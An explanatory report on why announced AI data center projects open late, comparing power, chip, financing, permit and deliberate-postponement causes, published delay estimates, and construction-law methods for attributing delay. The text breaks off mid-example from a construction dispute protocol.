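# Telling power limits, chip shortages and deliberate postponement apart in delayed AI data center projects

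## What must happen before an announced AI data center runs?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. It needs far more electricity than an ordinary data center. In November 2026 the largest was a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

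The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected that spending to rise another 75% in 2026, but it also expected that some announced projects would never be built. Companies often announce a data center years before it can run, and many data centers open later than promised.

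An announced AI data center project goes through about a dozen stages: land, a request for grid power, permits, financing, a tenant contract, equipment orders, the outer building, electrical and cooling work, a live power supply, chips, testing and first paid use. Several of these overlap, and no single company controls them all.

### Who does what

The developer acquires the land, applies for power, obtains the permits and hires the builders. A utility builds the local lines and substation and delivers the electricity. In much of the United States, a separate grid operator runs the regional transmission network under federal rules, and state commissions oversee how utilities recover their costs from customers.

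Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. They both build data centers and lease them from other companies. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips, often to hyperscalers and AI developers. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the chips to train models and serve customers. Lenders matter more than they used to because data center investment has outgrown what the companies can fund from their own balance sheets, as the IEA notes.

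One site can involve most of these parties. In Saline, Michigan, Related Digital is developing a $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026). A data center's owner and user can also be rivals. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. So the company that publicly explains a delay may have played no part in causing it.

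### From bare land to paid use

Developers choose land largely for the power they can get there, then request interconnection, the process by which a utility or grid operator studies, approves and builds a large customer's connection to the grid. Engineers generally take the capacity of the existing lines and substations, subtract what other customers have reserved, and compare the remainder with demand at the yearly peak, as Song, Kong and colleagues explain in *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of data center power engineering. If too little capacity remains, the developer waits for new equipment. Early applicants traditionally got priority, so developers rushed to apply. Some filed speculative requests, for projects that lacked the land, money, permits or customer they needed. Britain changed its rules in 2025, and Germany and Texas in 2026, to prioritize the projects most ready to build.

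Local authorities typically require air, water and building permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out that even a data center that runs on grid power normally needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute. Local authorities can also hold up a project after its plans are well advanced. Song and colleagues mention a utility authority near Detroit that suspended one data center's water supply for 12 months.

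Financing and the tenant contract tend to go together, since a signed tenant gives a lender some assurance of repayment. Lenders are cautious because the sums are large and are spent before revenue comes in. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of computing capacity requires $38 billion in capital, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. Amazon told its shareholders in 2026 that it typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component.

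Developers have to order heavy electrical equipment well before they can install it. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to IEA figures that Song and colleagues cite.

Builders then start the visible work of clearing the land and putting up the shell, which is the outer building before any electrical, cooling or computing equipment goes in. This can go very fast. At one Meta site in 2025, the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing, according to the satellite record in SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). Meta put its chips in climate-controlled fabric "tents" there while the permanent buildings were still going up. SynMax, which sells construction monitoring, treats such projects as outliers. For an ordinary building, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which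 allows for interior work, server racks and networking. If the cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then, Epoch pushes its estimate back until there is evidence of both.

A site is energized once it has a live power supply that can carry the planned load. For a grid connection, the grid operator and the data center first run tests together, and unexpected problems can add further delay. The alternative is on-site generation, for example with gas turbines. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) proposes a sequence that uses both. Turbines and batteries run the first buildings after about 24 months. The main transformer is installed by about month 36, still without grid power, and the grid connection follows at 48 to 60 months. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, follows the same general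 plan, with on-site gas first and the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

The chips usually arrive late, though buyers reserve them long before. Epoch AI assumes one quarter between the sale of a chip and its use when it lacks better information. The owner can charge customers for the servers only after technicians install and test them.

### Why the schedules do not match

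Some of these steps take months and others take most of a decade.

| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finished roof to first operation | about 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Battery system, order to delivery | 9–15 months | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Small gas turbine, order to delivery | 18–24 months | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Building a data center | 18–36 months | Song and colleagues |
| High-voltage circuit breaker, order to delivery | 12–57 months | Ghosh and colleagues |
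| Main substation transformer, order to delivery | 36–52 months | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Grid interconnection | 48–60 months | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Grid work as a whole | 5–10 years | Song and colleagues |

A developer who breaks ground and applies for power on the same day can therefore finish the building before it has a power supply. Song and colleagues report that this has happened.

The wait for a connection depends heavily on location. Song and colleagues give lead times, from planning to connection, of ten years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, seven in Virginia, five in Atlanta, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist put the longest regional waits in the United States at about seven years in *Large Load Reform*. In June 2026 federal regulators gave six grid operators, which serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity load, 60 days to show that their rules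 for connecting large customers were adequate.

These waits seem inconsistent with how quickly the largest sites have been built. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the campuses it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction began. The low end relies on xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years.

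Part of the answer is that the timelines are measured from different starting points. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing, which excludes any years the developer spent in a grid queue beforehand. Its database also omits planned sites that have not started construction or seem unlikely to finish, which removes many of the projects that never secured power. Developers also seek out places with short waits for grid power, or generate their own. One to three years is a fair estimate of construction time, but it is too optimistic as a forecast for a project that has only been announced.

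### IT power and facility power

Announcements give the size of a data center in megawatts or gigawatts, often without saying which megawatts. IT power is the electricity available to servers and networking. Facility power is the total the site needs, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio between them at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

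Epoch AI uses 1.2 by default for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings waste less, and 1.4 for everyone else.

In November 2026, Epoch AI put Stargate Abilene's IT power at about 824 MW. That corresponds to about 1,154 MW of facility power if the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.4, or about 989 MW if it is 1.2. Crusoe, the developer, had planned a campus with 1.2 GW of facility power, so the shortfall is about 4% at the ratio of 1.4. Comparing the 824 MW of IT power directly with the planned 1,200 MW would make it seem that almost a third of the campus was missing.

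Only part of a site's IT power reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that, with a typical Nvidia system, a site needs 2.44 watts of facility power for every watt its AI chips use, so the chips get about 41% of facility power. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is too wide a margin to prove that a site is a hundred megawatts short.

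### What "delay" can mean

Suppose a company issues a press release announcing that a campus will open in January 2027, but its contract with the tenant sets an April date. The company later tells investors to expect September. A realistic schedule, based on the main transformer's delivery date, would have put the opening in November from the start. If the campus opens in September, it is eight months late against the press release, five months late against the contract, on time against the latest guidance to investors and two months early against the realistic schedule.

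Delays look longest when measured against the dates in press releases, because anyone can announce a date. Nearly 600 projects were originally announced to open in 2026, but by April of that year SynMax considered only about 200 likely to do so. Yet SynMax also found that build times had fallen by five months for projects that broke ground.

The contract date determines who bears the cost of a delay. After New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Oracle's Project Jupiter data center in the state, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which invokes events outside a company's control. Oracle wanted to protect itself financially against delay or cancellation, according to the *Utility Dive* report that The Week summarizes.

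Comparing a company's results only with its latest guidance can miss a delay, because the company may already have lowered that guidance to account for it. For example, the Australian operator NEXTDC removed about A$140 million of contracts from its guidance for the 2027 financial year when the power line for its M3 site stalled, according to Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026), a newsletter.

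A realistic schedule is the best basis for a forecast, but it has to be estimated, and a range of dates works better than a single date.

Large campuses also open in phases, so part of a site can be on time while the rest is late. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to run by March 2026 and the whole campus by September 2027. A year later, it had moved full completion to the second quarter of 2028. That slip of seven to nine months is measured against an outsider's forecast and does not show whether the first phase opened on time. Epoch AI also compared companies' statements and found that some use "operational" to mean the day a site first draws power for operation, while others mean the day its first computers come online.

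### The possible causes

The explanations for a late data center fall into five groups.

- **Power.** The site has no energized supply, or too small a one, because the grid connection or the on-site generation is not ready.
- **Chips.** The building has power and cooling but not enough servers to fill it. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to last through at least the end of 2027.
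- **Money.** The owner wants to build on schedule but cannot raise the funds on workable terms. This is a financing limit.
- **Choice.** The owner could build on schedule and decides to wait, which is a discretionary deferral.
- **Construction or permission.** Workers or building equipment are lacking, a permit is late, or local opposition stops the work. Google halted work on two data centers in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, The Week reports.

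The groups overlap. Project Jupiter lost a pipeline because of a regulator's decision, so a permit refusal became a possible power shortage. A project can also have several of these problems at once, with only one being the binding constraint, the requirement that would have to be eased for the project to open sooner. A forecaster needs to know which one it is because a company can often send chips meant for a site without power to one that has it, whereas a chip shortage lowers total computing capacity no matter how many buildings are ready.

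## How many AI data center projects are late?

Just over a quarter of data center projects missed their opening dates in the past, and most forecasts for 2026 put the share between 30% and 50%. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, rejects those forecasts and has barely changed its own estimate of what will open in 2026. Much of the dispute is about which projects to count.

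### The published counts

The best-known estimate comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a company that sells data on energy projects. In February 2026 it was tracking 777 data centers worldwide, each larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 GW. Roughly 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were scheduled to open in 2026. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of that capacity not to open by the end of the year.

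The range is a judgement based on the previous year's record. Sightline analyst Wang explained in *Data center outlook* (2026) that 26% of the capacity the company expected in 2025 slipped, and another 10% of projects moved their opening dates without much notice, for a total of roughly 36%. Wang told Latitude Media (2026) that 2026 would probably be harder, because developers had planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labour and equipment.

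It is unclear what the 26% is a percentage of. Wang's outlook gives it as a share of capacity, while Latitude Media and Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) give it as a share of 110 projects, or about 29 projects. One late 1 GW campus adds as much to a capacity figure as twenty late 50 MW sites.

Sightline's construction data suggest a worse year than its headline does. Only about 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction in February. The other 11 GW, or 69%, showed no visible work, and Sightline puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months. Sightline said this capacity could still open in 2026 with a dramatic acceleration, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). It was either counting on such an acceleration or suspected that work had begun at sites where it had not yet seen any.

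Currence's July 2026 outlook repeats Sightline's February figures and adds no new evidence. The two are the same company; Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, announced the name change in June 2026 in *The IPO boom is back, baby! #300*. Patrizio (2026) covered the outlook in late July in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, and all the main numbers matched February's, including the 5 GW under construction, which five months of building would have changed. Zou and Taylor also wrote that roughly half of announced US capacity will never get built. This is a forecast of cancellations across all years, which is easy to confuse with the forecast of delays in 2026.

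In April 2026 the satellite-monitoring firm SynMax estimated that about 40% of the US projects it examined would miss their scheduled dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. SynMax checked images of building sites against permits and company statements. One of the projects was a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, meant for OpenAI and due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of development on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said the work was on schedule.

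SynMax's 40% figure excludes delays of less than three months, so the share of projects that are late by any amount must be higher. It also seems to exclude most projects that never reached construction. SynMax's wider count, which covers all projects originally announced for 2026, implies that about two-thirds will miss that date.

Goldman Sachs' commodity analysts, who had a longer record to draw on, found in *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), published in May, that about 72% of US data centers due within the following four quarters had opened on time. The other 28% is close to Sightline's 26%, although the bank used a different database, from a firm called Aterio. The analysts expected only about 60% of scheduled capacity to open on time over the next year, and about 50% over the next two years. In late September, *The data center boom continues apace, but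 projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) still cited this May estimate of 50% to 60%.

Goldman's percentages are easier to use than its gigawatt figures. The bank lists 13.6 GW as scheduled to open in 2026. It also reports that 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter and forecasts another 11.5 GW for the remaining three, supposedly adjusted for delays. The last two figures total 13.7 GW, so either the adjustment removed nothing or the "scheduled" figure already includes it.

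In June the investment bank Jefferies told The Register that only 12 GW of the 24 GW of data center capacity scheduled for 2026 in the United States was under construction. Sightline's US figures were about 12 GW scheduled and 5 GW under construction. The two firms roughly agree on the share that had not started, but Jefferies found more than twice as much capacity under construction.

| Source | Projects counted | What counts as late | Result |
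|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | 110 due in 2025, worldwide | Missed or moved date | 26%, plus 10% that moved dates with little notice |
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | About 140 due in 2026, worldwide, over 50 MW | Not open by year-end | 30–50% of capacity (forecast) |
| SynMax, April 2026 | US construction sites | More than three months late | About 40% (forecast) |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | US data centers due within four quarters | Not open on time | 28% historically, about 40% in the next year (forecast) |
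| Jefferies in The Register, June 2026 | 24 GW due in 2026, US | Construction not started | 50% |

Three of the forecasts centre on about 40%, but they are not independent, because they all start largely from dates that developers chose to announce.

### Why SemiAnalysis disagrees

SemiAnalysis sells a model that forecasts data center capacity site by site. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, June 2026) reported that the model's forecast for the end of 2026 had moved in six months by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers in North America build for themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they and others lease.

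The article responded to a claim that became exaggerated as news outlets repeated it. Bloomberg used Sightline's data on 1 April in a story about imported electrical parts. Within days, TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* reported that up to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Sightline had forecast only delays, and its forecast covered data centers worldwide. In February, its database listed only nine cancellations.

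SemiAnalysis objects to Sightline's denominator. It infers that Sightline tracks mainly large, publicly announced projects and so overrepresents ambitious campuses from inexperienced developers. Using satellite imagery, SemiAnalysis counted more than 5 GW under construction at sites the two largest hyperscalers were building for themselves, more than Sightline found for all companies combined.

Other data support this objection. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of capacity opening worldwide in 2025, according to Axios, while Goldman counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. Sightline leaves out smaller sites and anything announced before 2024, which probably explains some of the gap, but its list misses too much completed capacity to be a good basis for an industry-wide delay rate.

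SemiAnalysis also objects to treating announcements as schedules. It estimates that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so a new developer that announces a site in 2025 is unlikely to open it in 2026. The firm's model puts most such projects in 2028 or later. When one of them doesn't open in 2026, Sightline records a delay, even though SemiAnalysis had already forecast a later date.

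For the same reason, the 1% measures how much SemiAnalysis revised its forecasts, not the rate of delay. If SemiAnalysis had always expected a project to open two years late, it would have no reason to revise its forecast when that happened. Gains at some sites can also offset delays at others. A stable forecast is also not necessarily accurate. SemiAnalysis lists as a success its prediction that the neocloud CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but in June 2026 that prediction could only have matched the company's guidance, because the year had not ended.

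Both sides sell data and gain from the argument. Currence offers paying clients a database that scores how credible each project is, which is worth more if public announcements are unreliable. Knuhtsen and colleagues advertise the SemiAnalysis model throughout their article, which ends at a paywall. They blame rival estimates on people who compile press releases with AI coding tools, but do not show that Sightline worked that way. Both firms share their full project data only with customers, so outsiders cannot reproduce either count.

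### One pipeline with two delay rates

Suppose developers have announced 18 GW for a given year. Of this, 10 GW is in firm projects that have land, power and permits, and 8 GW is speculative. By the end of the year, 9 GW of the firm capacity has opened on time, 1 GW is late, and none of the speculative capacity has opened.

- Counting everything announced, the delay rate is (1 + 8) ÷ 18 = 50%.
- Counting only firm projects, it is 1 ÷ 10 = 10%.

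Both rates describe the same 9 GW of new data centers, but each applies only to the list it came from. Applying the 50% rate to the 10 GW of firm projects would give a forecast of 5 GW, and applying the 10% rate to the 18 GW of announcements would give 16.2 GW.

The rate for all announced capacity can also rise when the amount that opens stays the same. If developers announce another 4 GW of speculative projects for the same year and 9 GW still opens, the rate rises from 50% to 59%.

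Agreeing on a denominator would not settle the whole dispute, because Sightline, Jefferies and SemiAnalysis also disagree on the factual question of how many gigawatts are under construction.

### Speculative requests and the Texas queue

The speculative part can be large, as the grid queue in Texas shows. In April 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of connection requests from large customers, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for more than 87% of the requests, or about 357 GW. SemiAnalysis considered 311 GW of that to be "phantom", which leaves about 46 GW, or roughly an eighth of the data center requests.

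Many of these requests are duplicates. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions and then build only at the best site. A company that wants one 1 GW campus might apply in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which adds 3 GW to the queues. When it chooses Texas and withdraws the other two applications, the count of withdrawn projects rises by two, even though the company is building everything it planned.

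Other requests come from developers with little more than a plan. Fermi America raised $746 million on the stock market and proposed a 17 GW site in Amarillo, Texas, equal to a fifth of the state's record demand. It had no tenant or buildings, according to Energy Central's *A make it or break it year*.

Texas Senate Bill 6 made it harder to join the queue. Applicants must document that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the grid study and accept mandatory curtailment, which means cutting their power use when the grid is short of electricity. SemiAnalysis reports that speculative filings then began to slow, though it gives no figures. The site control rule probably deters more of these filings than the fee does, since a developer who applies at ten sites has to secure all ten, while the fee is trivial next to the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of computing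 capacity.

A signed agreement with a utility is better evidence than a place in the queue, but it does not show when a project will open. In August 2026, about 600 GW of proposed US projects were still looking for power and 183 GW had signed construction or supply agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. That 183 GW is more than twenty times the US capacity Goldman counted as opening in 2025, so most of it must be years away.

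### A test for taking a project seriously

SemiAnalysis considers a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

- **Land.** The developer has bought or leased the site, or has a signed purchase or exclusivity agreement.
- **Power.** The project has a grid interconnection or has bought on-site generation.
- **Permits.** The authorities have approved construction and, where the site makes its own power, the air emissions.

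It also looks for orders of equipment with long lead times, because those require deposits.

Several projects with 2026 dates were far from meeting them. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for developers, customers and partners. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026. A year later, SemiAnalysis found no physical progress in satellite images.

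Misreading a real project's schedule can badly distort a forecast. Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW site in San Marcos, Texas, but only 50 MW of it was due in 2026. Some public estimates listed all 1.2 GW as 2026 capacity, 24 times what the company had promised for that year. Cloudburst broke ground in November 2025 and won county approval in April 2026, but by June it had not started on the shell.

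Outside evidence also suggests that most failures come early. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that GlobalData, which keeps a database of construction projects, rates only a small share of the AI data centers announced in 2025 as highly likely to reach construction. Business Report adds that projects that break ground are generally more likely to finish, because by then the developer has more secure access to labour, equipment and money.

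The test is better at predicting whether a project will be built than when. It also doesn't cover whether the project has a signed customer and financing, and a site with land, power and permits can still stall if it lacks either one.

### Electricians and pipe fitters

Firm projects run late too, often for reasons other than power, chips or a decision to postpone. Goldman's analysts name labour and supply chain shortages as the most common causes of delay. Construction executives told the Financial Times that data center sites were particularly short of electricians and pipe fitters. These trades do most of their work after the shell is up, so a site that lacks them can look nearly finished from above and still be months from opening.

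The labor shortage extends well beyond data centers. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* cites an estimate that US construction lacks about 439,000 workers, with the gap concentrated in electrical work, plumbing and welding. It also cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 52% of construction firms reported staffing shortages that disrupted projects in 2025, up from 43% a year earlier.

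Neither figure can be converted into gigawatts. A shortage of electricians tends to delay many sites by weeks or months, and developers can partly offset it by spending more. In Abilene, hyperscalers have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and some are turning to factory-built modules that reduce the skilled work needed on location. The shortage is unlikely to ease soon. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring Despite Some Bumps* describes a continuing surge in new projects, all of which will need the same trades.

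### First-time developers

Sightline found that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. For a campus in New Jersey, for example, the neocloud Nebius hired DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 DataOne promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

The shell went up very quickly, but the electrical and mechanical work took much longer, and late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. SemiAnalysis's images from mid-December showed that some cooling units for the second 25 MW were still missing, so only about 25 MW of the promised 100 MW was running. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, 10 to 11 months after the announcement. That is very fast for the industry, but four or five months later than DataOne had promised. The developer was late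 mainly because its schedule left no room for ordinary problems.

Core Scientific, a newer operator, told investors it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, including capacity at its campus in Denton, Texas. It attributed delays to permitting and construction problems, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's new GB200 systems. Images from late October showed several buildings without cooling units, and SemiAnalysis concluded that the company would miss the date.

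These two cases involve a few hundred megawatts, a small amount compared with the 8.5 GW that opened in the United States in 2025. But the risk may be growing. According to a Financial Times analysis summarized in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), AI companies in a hurry for computing power have relied on inexperienced suppliers without properly checking their plans or finances.

Experienced developers also run late. QTS, one of the largest in the US, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction in February 2026 despite commitments to open it by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media. That is about 1.2 GW, several times what the two newer companies were due to deliver. Unlike most developers, QTS publishes the status of its projects, so its delays are easier to count.

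### Permits

A refused or late permit can delay even a project with a rich customer. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico needed permits to generate its own power and to bring in the gas.

The original plan had two gas-fired power plants, each just below the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger a stricter air review. The state's environment department calculated that they could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew both applications in late April and proposed fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons.

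Fuel cells still needed the pipeline. In March the State Land Office had refused to let it cross state land. In April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate pipelines, objected that the project lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. The deadline to fix this passed in May, and FERC began a full review. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast of first power from 2027 to 2029. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver to the customer in the first half of 2027.

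The pipeline was to carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, enough to generate roughly 2 to 2.5 GW at typical efficiencies. This one permit dispute therefore affects more capacity than the two first-time developers' delays combined, though the two-year delay is still a forecast by SemiAnalysis.

### Local opposition

Local opposition now stops far more projects than it used to. An analyst at the investment bank Baird counted two cancelled US data center projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Construction Owners' *Data center projects face rising delays*. In the first quarter of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 after local pushback, according to BCLP's *Compounding complexity in the data center build phase* (2026). Those projects would have used 3.5 GW and cost $42 billion.

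Opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier, according to a count by the firm Relae reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae's count is in dollars, but at the first-quarter cancellations' ratio of $12 billion per gigawatt, $64 billion would be a little over 5 GW.

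*Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports that by October, Goldman Sachs had counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed since January, and had linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. This seems to contradict the bank's statement in May that labour and supply chains were the most common causes. Most likely, the October list consists of projects whose trouble became public. News outlets report a council's refusal but usually not a two-month wait for electricians.

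It is hard to say how much usable capacity these cancellations removed. SemiAnalysis argues that opposition mostly stops rezoning proposals with no equipment on order, no grid agreement and no chance of opening in 2026. It also says that large companies hold land in several places, and often withdraw before a vote and move the project to a county with less opposition. Such a move delays the capacity somewhat but does not remove it.

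Established companies also lose sites. In December 2025, after months of protest over water, electricity and secrecy, developers withdrew a $1 billion project in Michigan that a local official linked to Meta. The township then suspended new proposals for six months while it rewrote its zoning rules. Wang called community resistance "now a true material driver of attrition".

### Moratoriums

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new data center permits. Legislators in at least 12 US states had proposed one by April 2026, and at least four Indiana counties had enacted one. According to SemiAnalysis, those four counties had no data centers and nothing beyond early plans. Maine's legislature passed a freeze on data centers larger than 20 MW until late 2027, which would have been the first statewide ban. The governor vetoed it, and Maine had less than 5 MW planned. By mid-2026, moratoriums had therefore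 delayed almost no capacity due that year.

Later restrictions could matter more, because opposition has since reached states where many data centers are planned. After the November midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, 2026). That figure is an upper limit on what new restrictions might affect, because the Texas queue suggests that much of this capacity would never have opened anyway.

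## What does it take to say that one cause delayed a project?

When a company gives several reasons for a delay, as Core Scientific did, the list does not show which of them pushed back the opening date. To attribute the delay to one cause, an analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. Construction lawyers and schedulers have methods for making this comparison at a single site, and development economists have tests for a whole economy.

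### The latest date

A data center can open once it has power, a finished building and chips, and once its owner has decided to go ahead. The opening date is therefore the latest of four dates:

opening date = latest of (power, building, chips, decision to proceed)

Suppose power for a campus is due on 1 June 2027, the building on 1 April and the chips on 1 May. The owner committed to the project long ago. If we ignore testing time, the campus will open on 1 June.

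Slack is how long a task can slip without delaying the opening. Here the building has two months of slack, the chips have one month and the power has none. Power is the binding constraint, because only earlier power would bring the opening forward. But if the utility delivered power three months early, the campus would open only one month early, on 1 May, because it would still have to wait for the chips.

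Tasks that follow one another share their slack. Suppose the shell is two months late and the electricians then take two weeks longer than planned. The building is ready on 15 June, two weeks after the power. The shell's delay had used up all the slack, so the electricians' much shorter delay made the building later than the power. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a British guide to settling disputes over late building work, warns that a contractor can end up paying damages for a delay that would have been harmless if the client had not used up the slack first.

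The latest-date rule identifies which requirement was met last, but not why it was late. A building can be late because electricians were scarce, because the owner ran out of money or because the owner told the builders to stop. The formula has no separate date for money because a financing limit delays the building or the chips.

### The but-for test

The usual test for a cause is whether the site would have opened on time without it. Hoshino, Livengood and Carson (2011) call this the "but-for" test in *Forensic Schedule Analysis*, which is practice 29R-03 of AACE International, a professional association for cost engineers.

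The test works well when a project has one serious problem, but it can fail when there are several. Hoshino and colleagues give the example of a building that finishes late because its drywall, the interior wall panels, went up late. The general contractor had been slow to hire a drywall installer, and the region was also short of drywall. Fixing either problem alone would not have prevented the delay, so, taken literally, the test implies that neither one caused it.

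By this test, the late shell and the slow electricians each delayed the project. Avoiding either delay would have made the building ready early enough, in mid-April without the shell's delay or on 1 June without the electricians' delay.

### A grid delay that looks like a choice

Suppose that, under the original plan, the utility tells the owner in February 2027 that power will arrive nine months late, on 1 March 2028. The building now has 11 months of slack and the chips have ten. The owner gains nothing by hurrying, and chips delivered in May 2027 would sit unused until March 2028. So the owner sends most of the builders to another site, moves the building's completion to 1 January 2028 and postpones the chips to 1 February.

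The grid delayed the campus, though an observer who visits in September 2027 sees an unfinished building, no construction under way and no chips, as if the owner had lost interest. If power had stayed on schedule, the campus would have opened on 1 June 2027. With the power delay, it could not have opened before 1 March 2028, even if the owner had kept building at full speed.

To measure how much the grid delayed the campus, the observer has to imagine that neither the grid delay nor the owner's responses to it had happened. Asking what would happen if the power came on tomorrow is useful for estimating how soon the campus could open. If the power came on in September 2027, the campus would still have to wait for its chips until 1 February 2028, only a month before the expected opening. Judging by that month, the observer would wrongly conclude that the grid explains only one month of the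 nine-month delay.

The slowdown can also add to the delay. If the postponed chips arrive on 15 April 2028 instead of 1 February, the campus opens on 15 April. The grid accounts for the first nine months of the delay and the postponed chips for the last six weeks.

### When the owner stopped first

In a version of this case with one fact changed, the owner stops work in January 2027 because it expects weaker demand, before it knows of any problem with the grid. It plans to restart in the autumn and finish the building on 1 December 2027. In March the utility announces the same nine-month delay. The campus still opens on 1 March 2028, and the site looks just as idle in early September 2027.

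The but-for test gives an odd result here. Without the pause, the campus would still have opened on 1 March 2028, so the pause seems to have caused no delay. Without the grid slip, it would have opened on 1 December 2027, so the grid slip caused three months of delay. Under this test, the other six months of delay have no cause.

Construction analysts can avoid this by adding each event to the schedule in the order it arose. The Society of Construction Law describes one such method, time impact analysis. The analyst updates the schedule to the moment just before an event, adds the event and notes how far the completion date moves. Applied to the two versions of the campus, it gives different answers:

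| Order of events | Delay from the owner's decision | Delay from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grid slips in February, owner then slows work | None | 9 months |
| Owner stops in January, grid slips in March | 6 months | 3 months |

The relevant date is when the owner learned of the grid problem, which may be well before the public did. If the utility had privately warned the owner in December 2026, the January stop would have been a response to the grid problem, even though the news came out only in March.

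Analysts disagree about how much later knowledge to use when they reconstruct a past schedule. Some use everything now known ("hindsight"), and others use only what people knew at the time. Hoshino and colleagues, who call the second approach "blindsight", suggest trying both when the results differ significantly. For a data center, blindsight suits explaining why the owner stopped, which depends on what it knew in January, while hindsight suits measuring the grid delay, which depends on when the power finally arrived.

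### Concurrent delay

Concurrent delay occurs when independent problems hold up a project at the same time. Normally a contractor that finishes late pays the client damages, and a client that causes a delay pays the contractor's extra costs. When both are responsible for the same period of delay, the contractor typically gets more time and neither side pays. So whichever side would otherwise have to pay has a reason to look for a delay caused by the other.

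Experts disagree about whether a problem counts as a cause of delay if the project was already going to be late. In an example from the Society of Construction Law, a contractor's failings will delay a building by five weeks, from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks after those failings, the client orders a change that would by itself have delayed the building from 1 to 14 February.

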